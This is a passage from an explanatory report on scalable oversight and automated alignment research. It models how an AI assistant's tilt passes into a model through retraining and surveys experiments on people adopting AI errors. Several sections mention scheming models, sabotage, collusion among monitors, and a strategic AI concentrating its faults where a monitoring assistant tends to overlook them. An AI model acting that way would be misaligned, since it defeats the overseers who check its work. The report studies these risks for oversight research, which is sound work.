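The paper argues that human and AI research differ in these ways but does not measure the differences. It suggests experiments that could measure them, such as having agents and non-experts work on problems whose answers specialists already know.

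Its argument also needs some adjustment before it applies to values. Whether a model is scheming is a fact, and people can be wrong about it however carefully they think. A safety researcher who reads every experiment may still misjudge what the results show together. The everyday case is more hopeful, because a reviewer misled by a tilted summary may only lack information, which reading the full conversation can often supply.

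### Ten studies that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues consider adding up evidence one of the hardest tasks to supervise. They imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next generation of AI is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they suggest that scheming is very unlikely. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, they could all be misleading even though each reports its own results correctly.

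If the odds that a system is safe start out even and each study doubles them, ten independent studies raise the odds to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. The chance of danger is then 1/1,025, or about 0.1%. But if the ten studies all rest on one shared assumption and deserve to count as only one study, the odds are 2 to 1 and the chance of danger is 1/3, or about 33%. Someone who counts them as ten independent studies would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than 300.

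In practice, researchers may think a shared assumption is probably right, say with a 90% chance. If it is right, a safe system always passes each study and a dangerous one passes half the time, so each pass doubles the odds of safety, as before. If it is wrong, the studies cannot detect the danger and every system passes. A dangerous system therefore passes all ten studies with probability 0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1, or about 10.1%. A safe system always passes all ten, so from even odds the chance of danger after ten passes is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. Even a thousand studies of the same kind would leave it at about 9%, because none of them would test the assumption.

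The same calculation applies to a company that treats ten good audits as ten separate reasons to trust a model when one AI judge scored them all. If there is a 10% chance that the judge cannot detect a certain harm, more audits by that judge will do little to protect the company from it. A single audit by people who read the transcripts themselves could help more than another hundred by the AI judge.

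Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an agent picks out a few key studies for people to examine closely, people have to trust its judgment about which studies matter. An agent with a tilt could choose only sound studies and still leave out the ones that would have revealed the tilt.

### Whether iteration can still correct it

Science has recovered from worse errors than these. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, on little evidence, that light travels through a substance called the ether. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 eventually led physicists to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues use this example and agree that repeated testing has often corrected poor judgment, but they argue that it works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well where they are not, as in psychology. A field can also become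 less reliable over time.

Charlie Griffin of AISI argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that alignment lacks safe feedback. The most direct way to test a drug is to give it to patients, but they may die if it fails. Experiments in a petri dish are safe but may not show what the drug does in a person. Other fields have useful options in between. A developer who wants an AI to make money can try it with a simulated trading account, then with a real one, and survive some losses. But nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence and then adjust its training, because the failure would be catastrophic. Asking people whether alignment research looks good is safe, but it may reward research that only looks good.

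Griffin thinks much depends on whether alignment has reasonably safe and direct tests, and on whether progress is gradual enough for lessons from one system to apply to the next. One reader replied that progress has so far been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases. If that lasts, each generation gives developers some warning about the one after it.

This answer is strong for the catastrophic errors it concerns, but weaker for a slight tilt in everyday advice. A chatbot that gives family pressure too little weight does some harm, but developers can release it, learn from the results and correct it. However, the feedback is faint and slow. The woman in the lending example may regret the loan three years later, and she would have no reason to connect this with a summary she never saw. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives leaded gasoline as an example of a harm that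 ordinary testing missed, because a test would have had to run for decades at large scale. The comparison is particularly apt because lead also impaired the minds of the people who were supposed to notice the problem. Someone who collected outcomes over several years could still detect the effect of a tilt, as long as they had not relied on the assistant to choose which outcomes to record.

Another reply is that research done only by people is biased too. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, and list shared human biases and shared methods among the reasons why errors are correlated across studies. AI adds correlations from shared weights and training. But Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that if AI speeds up the development of more powerful systems while safety research depends on a small number of people, that research may come too late. He thinks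 developers should try extremely hard to automate safety research, despite the many ways the attempt could fail.

Alignment has kept improving. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* credits this partly to models that monitor other models, which is possible because, as of March, there was little sign of serious scheming or collusion among them. The lack of such signs is good evidence against sabotage but much weaker evidence against a shared tilt, because two models can report honestly, never coordinate and still overlook the same harm.

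Finally, people who know that AI work contains errors can trust it less. They would then learn less from each result, and the main harm would be slower progress rather than false confidence. This is a reasonable defense against counting ten studies as ten independent pieces of evidence when they aren't. It does less against a tilt, because people need to know which way to adjust. A reviewer who trusts every summary half as much still doesn't know that the summaries leave out family pressure.

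## A simple model of when a tilt shrinks, persists or grows

A reviewer who gives a tilted summary half as much weight still leans the wrong way, but by less, and over many rounds of retraining this can make a large difference. Much also depends on what he relies on instead. His own reading of the conversation may pull the model back toward the intended values each time, whereas a second summary from a similar AI probably leans the same way as the first. This reasoning supports the view that the outcome depends on how much of the correction signal is independent of the tilt. If that view is right, correction converges on the intended values under some conditions and settles on the tilt under others, and a little algebra can show what those conditions are.

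### The model

The model below is an illustration made for this report, not taken from a published source. It represents a tilt as a single number, where zero means no departure from the intended values. In the lending example, a tilt of 1 might mean that the share of conversations in which the chatbot encourages risky loans is one percentage point higher than fully informed reviewers would want.

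| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b | tilt of the model under review |
| h | tilt of unassisted human judgment |
| r | weight the overseer gives the assistant, from 0 to 1 |
| s | share of the model's current tilt that the assistant carries |
| c | the assistant's own fixed tilt |
| k | step size: the fraction of the gap that training closes in each round |

The assistant's total tilt is sb + c. The part sb rises and falls with the model's tilt, as it would if developers built each new assistant from the latest version of the model, while c stays the same. The tilt of an older assistant that nobody retrains therefore counts as c, even if it was initially the same as that of the model under review. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes an evaluator with a fixed bias from one that developers revise using outputs it helped select. The revised evaluator's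 blind spots may grow stronger with each round.

The overseer averages his own judgment with the assistant's, so his assisted judgment has this tilt:

(1 − r)h + r(sb + c)

Averaging is a reasonable first guess at how people use advice from machines. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, had 89 people estimate the mix of two colors in a display, see a machine's recommendation and then estimate again. Some participants gave distant recommendations more or less weight, but a simple average described the participants best. The weight, r, is the distance a person moves divided by the distance to the advice, so someone who goes from 40 to 50 after seeing a recommendation of 60 has an r of 0.5.

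In a meta-analysis of 129 datasets, mostly about numerical estimates, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) found that people gave average weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 to advisors whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports 0.65 for a company's AI and 0.55 for a personal one, pooled over its forecasting tasks. People in such experiments make their own estimate before they see the advice. A reviewer who reads only the summary has little basis for an estimate of his own, so his r could be much closer to 1.

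Training then moves the model a fraction k of the way toward the assisted judgments. If the model's tilt is 1, the judgments' tilt is 0.6 and k is one half, the next version has a tilt of 0.8. The model stops changing when its tilt equals that of the judgments:

b = (1 − r)h + rsb + rc

Collecting the terms in b and dividing by 1 − rs gives the resting point:

b* = [(1 − r)h + rc] / (1 − rs)

Each round multiplies the distance between b and b* by 1 − k(1 − rs). If k is between 0 and 1 and rs is below 1, this factor is also between 0 and 1, so the tilt approaches b* from any starting point. The step size k affects only how quickly it does so. If b* is positive, a tilt larger than b* shrinks and a smaller one grows.

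The model's original tilt doesn't appear in the formula for b*, so its effect eventually disappears. Any tilt that remains comes from the judges, whether the reviewers or the assistant. Judges whose errors are independent of the model's can still make errors that the model learns, so independence is not enough to bring the model to the intended values.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a comparable result for a model that repeatedly trains on its own outputs after a human or AI checker has filtered them. In the paper's simple statistical setting, the model converges on the checker's estimate rather than the truth if the number of filtered examples keeps growing. A stricter checker speeds up convergence but doesn't change the estimate the model converges on. This case corresponds to r = 1 and s = 0, for which b* = c. The truth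 in the theorem is a set of numbers in an equation, so the result applies to values only by analogy.

### Inheriting a tilt and amplifying it

Suppose unassisted reviewers have no tilt, the assistant has a fixed tilt of 1, and reviewers give the assistant a weight of 0.8. If the assistant carries none of the model's tilt (s = 0), the resting point is 0.8. The model *inherits* only the part of the assistant's tilt that the reviewers adopt.

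If the assistant also carries 90% of the model's tilt (s = 0.9), the resting point is 0.8/0.28, or 2.86. The loop amplifies the tilt, leaving the model with almost three times as much as the assistant started with. If the model starts with no tilt and training copies the judgments completely in each round (k = 1), the model's tilt after one round is 0.8. The next assistant adds 90% of that to its own fixed tilt of 1, which makes 1.72, and 80% of this reaches the model, raising its tilt to 1.38. After the third round it is 1.79. Each increase is 72% of the one before, so the increases add up to 2.86.

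Giving the assistant less weight prevents this. With r = 0.2 and s still at 0.9, the resting point is 0.24. When h is zero, the model's tilt ends up larger than the assistant's fixed tilt if r(1 + s) is greater than 1. For s = 0.9, that means r above about 0.53. Some of the average weights in the advice experiments are above that value and some are below it.

Developers could also leave r at 0.8 and collect some judgments without the assistant. If a quarter of the judgments are unassisted, the average weight falls to 0.6 and the resting point drops from 2.86 to 1.30. If half are unassisted, it drops to 0.63. Switching every reviewer to a less closely related assistant, with s = 0.5, would give 1.33, about the same as making a quarter of the judgments unassisted. All these figures assume that unassisted reviewers have no tilt.

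A theorem about models that train on their own labels has the same form. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, consider a dataset that grows each round by some examples that people label and others that the current model labels. If training adds at most a certain amount of bias to what the data already contain, the total increase never exceeds that amount times the ratio of all new labels to human ones. With 20 human labels for every 80 from the model, the limit is five times that amount, however many rounds follow. The ratio equals 1/(1 − rs) if rs is the share of new labels that come from the model. But the theorem assumes that the model has no influence on the human labels, so it would not cover labels from people who had read AI summaries.

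Even when independent evidence exists, it can carry too little weight. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of people who keep measuring an unknown quantity while an AI combines their beliefs and reports the result to them. Each person treats the report as new evidence, although it already contains their own belief. The outcome depends on the number of people multiplied by the AI's trust in each person and by each person's trust in the AI. If this product is 1 or less, everyone reaches the truth, but if it is greater than 1, they almost surely never do. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 once trust on each side is above 0.1, where 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own.

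Everyone in that group keeps making honest, independent measurements, but the double counting increases the apparent certainty of the shared belief faster than new measurements can correct the belief. The simple model can't reproduce this because the weights on the reviewer and the assistant always add up to one.

### When the reviewers lean too

People working alone can also have a tilt. If h = 1, a model that learns only from unassisted judgments ends up with a tilt of 1. An assistant with r = 0.8, s = 0.5 and no fixed tilt would lower the resting point to 0.33.

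When h is positive and the assistant leans the same way, help lowers the resting point exactly when c is less than (1 − s)h. This means the assistant must lean less than the reviewers do when it judges a model that has their tilt. The weight r doesn't affect whether this condition holds, but relying more on the assistant makes its effect larger, whether good or bad. The condition is hard to meet when the assistant is closely related to the model. With s = 0.9 and h = 1, for example, help lowers the resting point only if the assistant's fixed tilt is below 0.1.

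### Slow correction

When neither the reviewers nor the assistant adds a tilt (h = c = 0), the resting point is zero and correction eventually works, but it may take a long time. With k = 0.5, unassisted judgment halves the model's tilt each round, so a tilt of 1 falls to 0.001 after ten rounds. With r = 0.8 and s = 0.9, each round removes only 14%, and 0.22 remains after ten. A developer with time for only three rounds would release a model with a tilt of 0.64 instead of 0.13.

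If r and s are both 1, the judgments lean exactly as far as the model does, so reviewers find nothing to correct. If the assistant also had even a small fixed tilt, the model's tilt would grow by kc each round without limit.

### Errors too small to notice

So far we have assumed that reviewers respond to any difference between the model's behavior and their own judgment. More realistically, they overlook differences below some detection threshold d. If h = c = 0 and the model's tilt is b, the assisted judgments have a tilt of rsb, and the visible difference is (1 − rs)b. Correction therefore stops once b falls to d/(1 − rs).

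With d = 0.1, unassisted reviewers stop correcting at a tilt of 0.1. Reviewers with r = 0.8 and s = 0.9 stop at 0.36, because their own judgments then lean by 0.26 and the remaining difference is too small for them to notice.

Assistants can also lower the threshold by finding errors that people would miss. Their help removes more of the tilt only if it brings d below 1 − rs times its unassisted value, which here means from 0.1 to below 0.028. A good assistant might manage that, and it is easier when people can hardly judge the material alone. If their unassisted threshold were 0.5, an assisted threshold of 0.1 would be enough, since correction would then continue until the tilt fell to 0.36. But the assistant has to lower the threshold for the particular tilt being corrected, and a critic that catches nearly every factual error may do nothing to lower the threshold for condescension.

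If the assistant has a fixed tilt, the threshold applies to the distance from b*, not from zero. With c = 1, r = 0.8 and s = 0.9, reviewers who examine a model with no tilt see an error of 0.8 and start correcting it. They stop only when its tilt reaches about 2.5. Finding and fixing errors therefore doesn't prove that a model is getting closer to the intended values.

### What the model leaves out

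A real system can have many tilts at once, and s may differ for each. Suppose r = 0.8 and k = 0.5 for both factual errors and condescension, but s is 0.2 for factual errors and 0.9 for condescension. After ten rounds, an initial tilt of 1 falls to 0.004 for factual errors and 0.22 for condescension. An overall score that averaged the two would fall by 89%, but it would not show that nearly all the remaining tilt was condescension.

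The weight r can also change with experience, so an assistant that is safe while reviewers are wary of it could become harmful once they are used to it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap", in which an assistant that matches its user closely gains more trust, and its growing influence then keeps the user tied to the preferences it learned earlier. In the simulations of *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), trust in each round is 60% of the previous trust plus 40% of the AI's confidence. If the AI stayed 90% confident, trust would rise from 0.2 to 0.75 in three rounds. If r rose in the same way, with s = 0.9, c = 1 and h = 0, the resting point would go from 0.24 to 2.3.

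The share s may change too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so s might rise just as people come to need more help.

Training can also make a model more tilted than the judgments it learns from. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of female health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, that look the same for both jobs. A classifier that always gives its best guess will label every worker a nurse, so a 67% majority becomes 100% in a single round. A classifier that guessed "nurse" two-thirds of the time would keep the original proportion.

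The model also allows a tilt to grow only if the judges lean. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how one can grow even if no reviewer likes the bias. When an AI model's better answers also carry a bias, reviewers who pick the better answer pick the bias with it. In one test, a reward model based on such choices gave the biased answer a higher score in 76.9% of cases. A strategic AI model could also concentrate its faults where the assistant tends to overlook them, which would make s largest where the tilt was worst.

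Finally, the starting point may matter more than the equation suggests. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analyzes retraining in which a model's owner and its users both select which outputs to keep. The long-run result depends on how closely their preferences agree. The paper proves that no such process can do all three of the following: preserve diversity, give both sides equal influence, and make the result independent of the starting point.

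### Where the three views part

The basin-of-attraction argument requires rs to stay below 1, h and c to be close to zero, and d to keep falling. Reviewers can rely heavily on the assistant as long as these conditions hold. Christiano's corrigible assistant would treat its own fixed tilt as an error to report and would point out small faults that reviewers had missed, so it would reduce both c and d. Wei Dai's objection concerns h, because even a model that learns only from unassisted people ends up with their tilt. When rs is below 1 in the equation, the tilt ends at the same value wherever it starts. This result depends on the assumption that the assistant stays willing to accept correction, but Christiano expects a large enough error to destroy that willingness.

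The argument that correction settles on the tilt assumes a high r and either an s near 1 or a c that leans the same way as the model. The claim that training leaves the tilt in place is literally true only in special cases, such as when rs = 1 or the model starts at b*. The weaker claim that training leaves a large part of the tilt in place is much easier to satisfy. For example, if a frozen assistant has the model's original tilt of 1 and a weight of 0.8, training reduces the model's tilt only to 0.8, even with perfectly accurate reviewers. Gillen's argument about running out of visible errors depends mainly on d and would apply even if r were zero, though an assistant with a large s makes the problem worse.

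Those who think the outcome depends on independence make no general assumption about the size of r or s. If unassisted judgment, or another source with little tilt, keeps enough weight, they expect convergence near the intended values. Otherwise they expect a lasting tilt. The three views therefore differ largely over quantities that experiments could measure.

The evidence on r includes *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which found that groups of raters were right on 36.7% of the questions that a model got wrong, but on only 20.6% when they had AI help. For s, researchers mostly have correlations between errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.42 between leading AI judges from different companies, and 0.07 between leading judges and open-weight ones. These correlations don't measure s, because two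 judges can fail on the same hard cases without leaning in the same direction, and a small common lean may hardly affect the correlation.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of a fixed tilt, having found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models. Researchers could measure the threshold d fairly easily by planting tilts of known size and finding the smallest that reviewers notice.

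The hardest quantity to measure is h. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from AISI, proposes methods that work if people are wrong on no more than a small fraction of questions, even when nobody knows which ones. A commenter asked how anyone could check that fraction for questions without known answers. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers for comparison. For values, this comparison would show how far hurried reviewers differ from careful ones, but not whether the careful ones share a tilt.

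Measuring s poses the same difficulty. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studies AI systems that improve themselves under an AI judge and then face a separate audit. It uses λ for the share of the judge's bias that the auditor also has. If the judge's bias favors the final system over the original by five points and λ is 0.6, the audit will overstate the improvement by three points on average, even on new tasks. Choosing an auditor from another model family doesn't guarantee a low λ. The only way to estimate λ is to compare the auditor with a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's, such as an executable test, a fixed set of labels or an expert panel. An executable test can provide such a reference for a program, but people have to judge whether a chatbot gave family pressure enough weight, and their own tilt is unknown.

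## Whether human judges take over the assistant's errors

An assistant's tilt can distort correction only if people adopt it. Researchers can test whether people do by giving some of them flawed suggestions, letting others work alone, and comparing the two groups' judgments. Most such experiments involve labels or diagnoses, though a few involve decisions closer to values, such as whom to interview for a job.

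### Suggestions for a task with no answer key

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 people, who made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part of the experiment, participants read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination and marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or a wish to get back to normal. Five people judged each excerpt. Some worked alone, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, which they were free to ignore. Such themes have no answer key, and people in a preliminary test agreed with each other only to a low or moderate degree. In this respect, the task is more like deciding whether a summary gives family pressure enough space than like checking a fact.

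Without seeing the suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With the suggestions, a majority chose 81–87% of them, depending on how the interface presented them. All five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's labels without the suggestions and 38% when the interface highlighted the suggested answers in advance. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the increase, since the assisted annotators took no less time than the others, did about as well on questions that checked whether they understood the task, and reported understanding it better.

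GPT-4's own score also rose. Schroeder and colleagues scored its labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses labels in the answer key or adds labels that aren't there. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against a key from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against a key from people who had seen its suggestions as text, though its labels were the same both times. A developer who introduced AI-assisted reviewing between two versions of a model could see a similar jump and think the new version was much better.

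In this experiment, the assistant and the model being graded were the same model. If they are different models, the assistant's influence raises the graded model's grade only to the extent that the two make the same mistakes.

Researchers often check whether labels are reliable by measuring how much annotators agree, but this wouldn't reveal that annotators had adopted the assistant's errors. People who see the same suggestions will agree more often whether or not the suggestions are good, so their corrections can look more reliable even as they become less independent of the assistant.

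One rare theme shows how this can change the labels. People working alone found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data. People who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. An analyst using the second set would conclude that this motive was nearly five times as common, and GPT-4's score on the theme would rise from 0.36 to 0.81. Someone checking the 19 excerpts one at a time might find every label defensible. Like a value tilt, the shift is visible only when the counts are compared.

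Some of the shift may have been an improvement, since GPT-4 could have pointed out themes that people had overlooked. The experiment had no answer key, so it can show that people moved toward the model but not whether this made them less accurate. Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists, or people who know the community, might be harder to influence than paid crowdworkers.

### Errors that outlast the assistance

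Whether people are adopting errors is easier to tell when the task has right answers. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, had 86 medical students diagnose an invented disease by judging whether images of cell samples showed more dark or light cells. Half of the students saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, with each of 60 samples. The recommendations were right for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

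The assisted students misjudged 35% of those ten samples, while students working alone misjudged 1%, so nearly all the extra errors must have come from the advice. On the other samples the advice helped slightly, reducing errors from about 1% to almost none.

The researchers then turned the advice off and gave both groups 25 more samples. The students who had received the advice still misjudged 26% of the samples with the 40/60 mix, again compared with 1% in the other group. They also applied the error to new cases. Five samples contained equal numbers of dark and light cells, so neither diagnosis was correct. The students who had received the advice classified 76% of these in line with the faulty advice, compared with 39% for the others.

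The simple model treated the tilt of unassisted judgment, h, as fixed, but in this experiment it moved toward the assistant's. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use unassisted judgment to check a tilted assistant. A reviewer who has read the assistant's summaries for months may still weigh issues the way the assistant does, even when he reads a conversation in full. To get independent judgments, a developer may need people who have never used the assistant.

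The lasting effect may be weaker outside the laboratory. The second phase came directly after the first, so the error might have faded within days. The students had also only just learned the rule about colored cells, and a moral conviction held for years is probably harder to shift. But the students never learned whether their answers were right, and people who review AI advice often don't either.

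### Warning people about the errors

One remedy is to tell people that the assistant makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments with the same kind of task. The first involved 175 university students. With the AI on, those told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misjudged 13% of the affected samples, those told that 80% were correct misjudged 20%, and those told nothing about its accuracy misjudged 29%. The two messages are equivalent, but only the one about errors produced a statistically clear improvement over no information, and only in the second half of the assisted phase.

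In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors. The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated this test and added a group that never received advice:

| Group | Errors on affected samples, AI on | Errors after the AI was turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and a warning | 32% | 15% |
| Advice without a warning | 35% | 24% |
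| No advice | 4% | 6% |

The warning had almost no effect while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that it reduced the lasting effect, because afterward the warned group no longer differed clearly from people who had never had advice. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ clearly from each other. On its own, the third experiment is therefore weak evidence that the warning helps, although the results of all three experiments point in the same direction.

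In the third experiment, more than 80% of the assisted participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, and their average estimate of its error rate was about 20%, close to the true figure of 17%. They still followed about a third of the bad advice, which suggests that people can estimate an assistant's error rate well and still fail to recognize individual errors.

### Hiring and grading

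The hiring experiment comes closer to testing values, since most people would say that race shouldn't decide who gets an interview. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose three of five candidates to interview, in 1,526 scenarios covering 16 occupations. The researchers compared candidates with similarly strong work histories and signaled race through names and memberships. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, people chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the AI always recommended one group, people favored that group up to 90% of the time, whether the bias fitted common stereotypes or contradicted them.

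People followed weaker biases even more closely. When recommendations favored a group only as often as real language models had in a simulation, people's choices closely matched them. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, a commentary that cites the experiment, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) stress that participants resisted only when the bias was extreme and unmistakable. A value tilt is neither extreme nor unmistakable, so people may resist it less than they resist the crude errors in most experiments.

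Prior experience with hiring or AI didn't protect people from adopting the AI's errors. Their opinion of the recommendations affected whether they followed them, but even people who thought the recommendations poor or unimportant followed them in some conditions. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand helped somewhat, raising selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for a job by up to 13%.

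The 90% figure applies to close decisions. The candidates were about equally qualified, so following the AI had no obvious downside, and participants had only four minutes per scenario. They would presumably have resisted the AI more if one candidate had been clearly better. But close decisions are the ones a tilt is most likely to change.

Teachers also left AI errors uncorrected when the right grade was easy to work out. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to grade one piece of student work. Its five answers were already marked right or wrong, so a fair grade was plainly 8 out of 10 in one version and 2 in the other. Every teacher saw a proposed grade of 5, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grader.

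When the proposed grade of 5 was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade if they believed a colleague had proposed it, and 1.59 points if they believed an AI had. These raw averages differ by 14%, while Goulas and colleagues estimate a 22% difference using a regression. When 5 was too lenient, who teachers believed had proposed it made no clear difference. The direction of a tilt may therefore affect how easily people accept it. Teachers tended to leave a harsh grade in place if they saw the AI as capable and responsible, but they gave a lenient AI less credit. A summarizer that plays down harm errs on the lenient side, so reviewers might be more willing to question it than one that exaggerates harm.

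The experiment had no group without a proposed grade, so it measures the effect of the AI label, not of the suggestion itself. Still, the proposed grade was three points from the fair one, and the teachers' final grades were about half that far off. Teachers who were younger, highly educated and confident with technology deferred most to the harsh AI grade. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou argues that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that training should show them when their own judgment is likely to fail.

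### Experts who rely on AI too little

Other studies find that people don't use AI enough. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions less weight than the predictions' accuracy justified, and that seeing them didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average. This is good evidence that people don't simply copy AI output. But a radiologist can underuse a very accurate system and still give it enough weight to pick up some of its errors.

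The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. That mistake could make a shared tilt harder to notice. If a reviewer and an assistant both underrate family pressure, the reviewer will take the assistant's agreement as confirmation, even though both opinions may have the same source.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people also underused AI in an online fact-checking experiment, partly because they were too confident in their own information. But they made less effort when the AI was confident. An assistant can weaken human judgment even when people give its answers little weight, because they search less carefully for their own evidence. In the lending example, a reviewer might distrust a confident summary but still read less of the conversation than he would have without it.

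### Forecasters and the biases they already had

The strongest evidence against people taking over AI errors comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examines 179 questions on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. All were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and Spiro compared the community's forecasts just before the launch with its forecasts about three months later. The forecasts had moved toward those of three language models, but also toward what eventually happened. Once Spiro accounted for the movement toward actual outcomes, the community had closed only about 2% of the gap between its forecasts and the models', which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

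The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't rule one out. But the 95% confidence interval extends only to about 7%, which makes a strong influence on this crowd unlikely.

The result is less informative about people who are looking at AI advice. Nobody knows how many of the forecasters consulted ChatGPT in its first few months, and the community forecast is a median, so a few people copying an AI would hardly move it. Spiro also generated the AI forecasts with models from around 2025, and those forecasts may differ from what ChatGPT would have told people at the time. The Metaculus community was also much more accurate than any of the models, so its members had good reason to trust their own judgment, whereas many reviewers need an assistant because they can't judge the material well alone.

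Spiro also compared the kinds of questions that people and models got wrong. Their biases were already similar before ChatGPT launched, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology questions, for instance, both overestimated the probability that something would happen by about 25 percentage points. If people had been learning their errors from the models, the correlation should have risen after the launch, but it fell to −0.28.

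Spiro attributes these biases to the human writing the models learned from. If he is right, AI may lock in errors that people already make, because it confirms a mistaken belief where a colleague might have challenged it. The evidence for this is thin. A correlation across five topics is very uncertain, the change after the launch could easily be due to chance, and Spiro calls the analysis suggestive.

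If he is right, though, reviewers who read the full conversations without the assistant's summaries would still share part of its tilt. Comparing their judgments with those of assisted reviewers would reveal only the part that the assistant adds.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues dispute the idea that models merely reflect human biases. They cite studies in which models exaggerated those biases or developed new ones, such as a preference for text written by AI. One of the three discloses owning equity in a company that works on removing bias from models. Both accounts could hold, since a model could inherit some biases and add others. Unassisted reviewers have a better chance of catching the added biases, which they don't already share.

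### How strong the reliance is

Some of these results can be put on the same scale as the weight r in the simple model, which is 0 for people who ignore the AI and 1 for people who copy it. In the hiring experiment, for example, choices moved from 50% to 90%. Copying the AI would have moved them to 100%, so the result is 40/50, or 0.8.

| Study | Judges and task | Movement toward the AI |
|---|---|---|
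| Wilson and colleagues | Participants choosing among similar candidates, with extreme AI bias | up to 0.8 |
| Schroeder and colleagues | Crowdworkers labeling themes, by majority vote | 0.7–0.8 |
| Vicente and colleagues | Medical students diagnosing an invented disease | 0.3 |
| Spiro | Metaculus community, with unknown use of AI | 0.02 |

These figures are only roughly comparable. The result for themes is based on majority votes, which can move further than the average person, and the forecasting average includes people who never consulted an AI. Even so, people followed the AI most when they had no clear answer to check it against. The medical students could see which color was more common, and they rejected about two-thirds of the bad advice. Forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, so those who have done well have a reason to trust their own judgment.

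When people judge an AI model's values, they usually can't see the right answer or get feedback later, so their reliance on an assistant might be closer to the top of the table than the bottom. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and none asked people to judge whether an AI had behaved well. People may also resist an assistant's advice more on moral questions. A student might reasonably expect a diagnostic system to read tissue samples better than he does, but a reviewer has less reason to trust an AI over himself on how much family pressure should matter.

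This kind of resistance works best when the assistant openly recommends a verdict, because a reviewer can reject a verdict he thinks is too lenient. A tilted summary gives him an incomplete picture of what happened without recommending a verdict he could reject, so the results of the experiments on facts may carry over fairly well to such cases.

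## Which forms of AI help pass on the fewest errors

The form of an AI assistant's help, as well as its accuracy, may affect how many errors it passes on. Sophie Bridgers's team at Google DeepMind tested this by showing human raters different parts of the reports written by its fact-checking assistant.

### Ten versions of a fact-checking task

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct. The assistant split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times per sentence, and the most common verdict became its final one. The assistant's confidence was the share of usable runs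 that gave that verdict, so it ranged from 50% to 100%.

The assistant alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Online raters working without it judged 75.1% correctly as individuals and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the assistant.

The main experiment had ten separate groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked without AI help, and the other nine saw different parts of the assistant's report, always with a warning that it could be misleading. On the 280 hard sentences, individual raters without AI help were right 67.3% of the time. Only the raters who saw the search results and selected quotations, with no explanation or verdict, did clearly better, at 73.3%.

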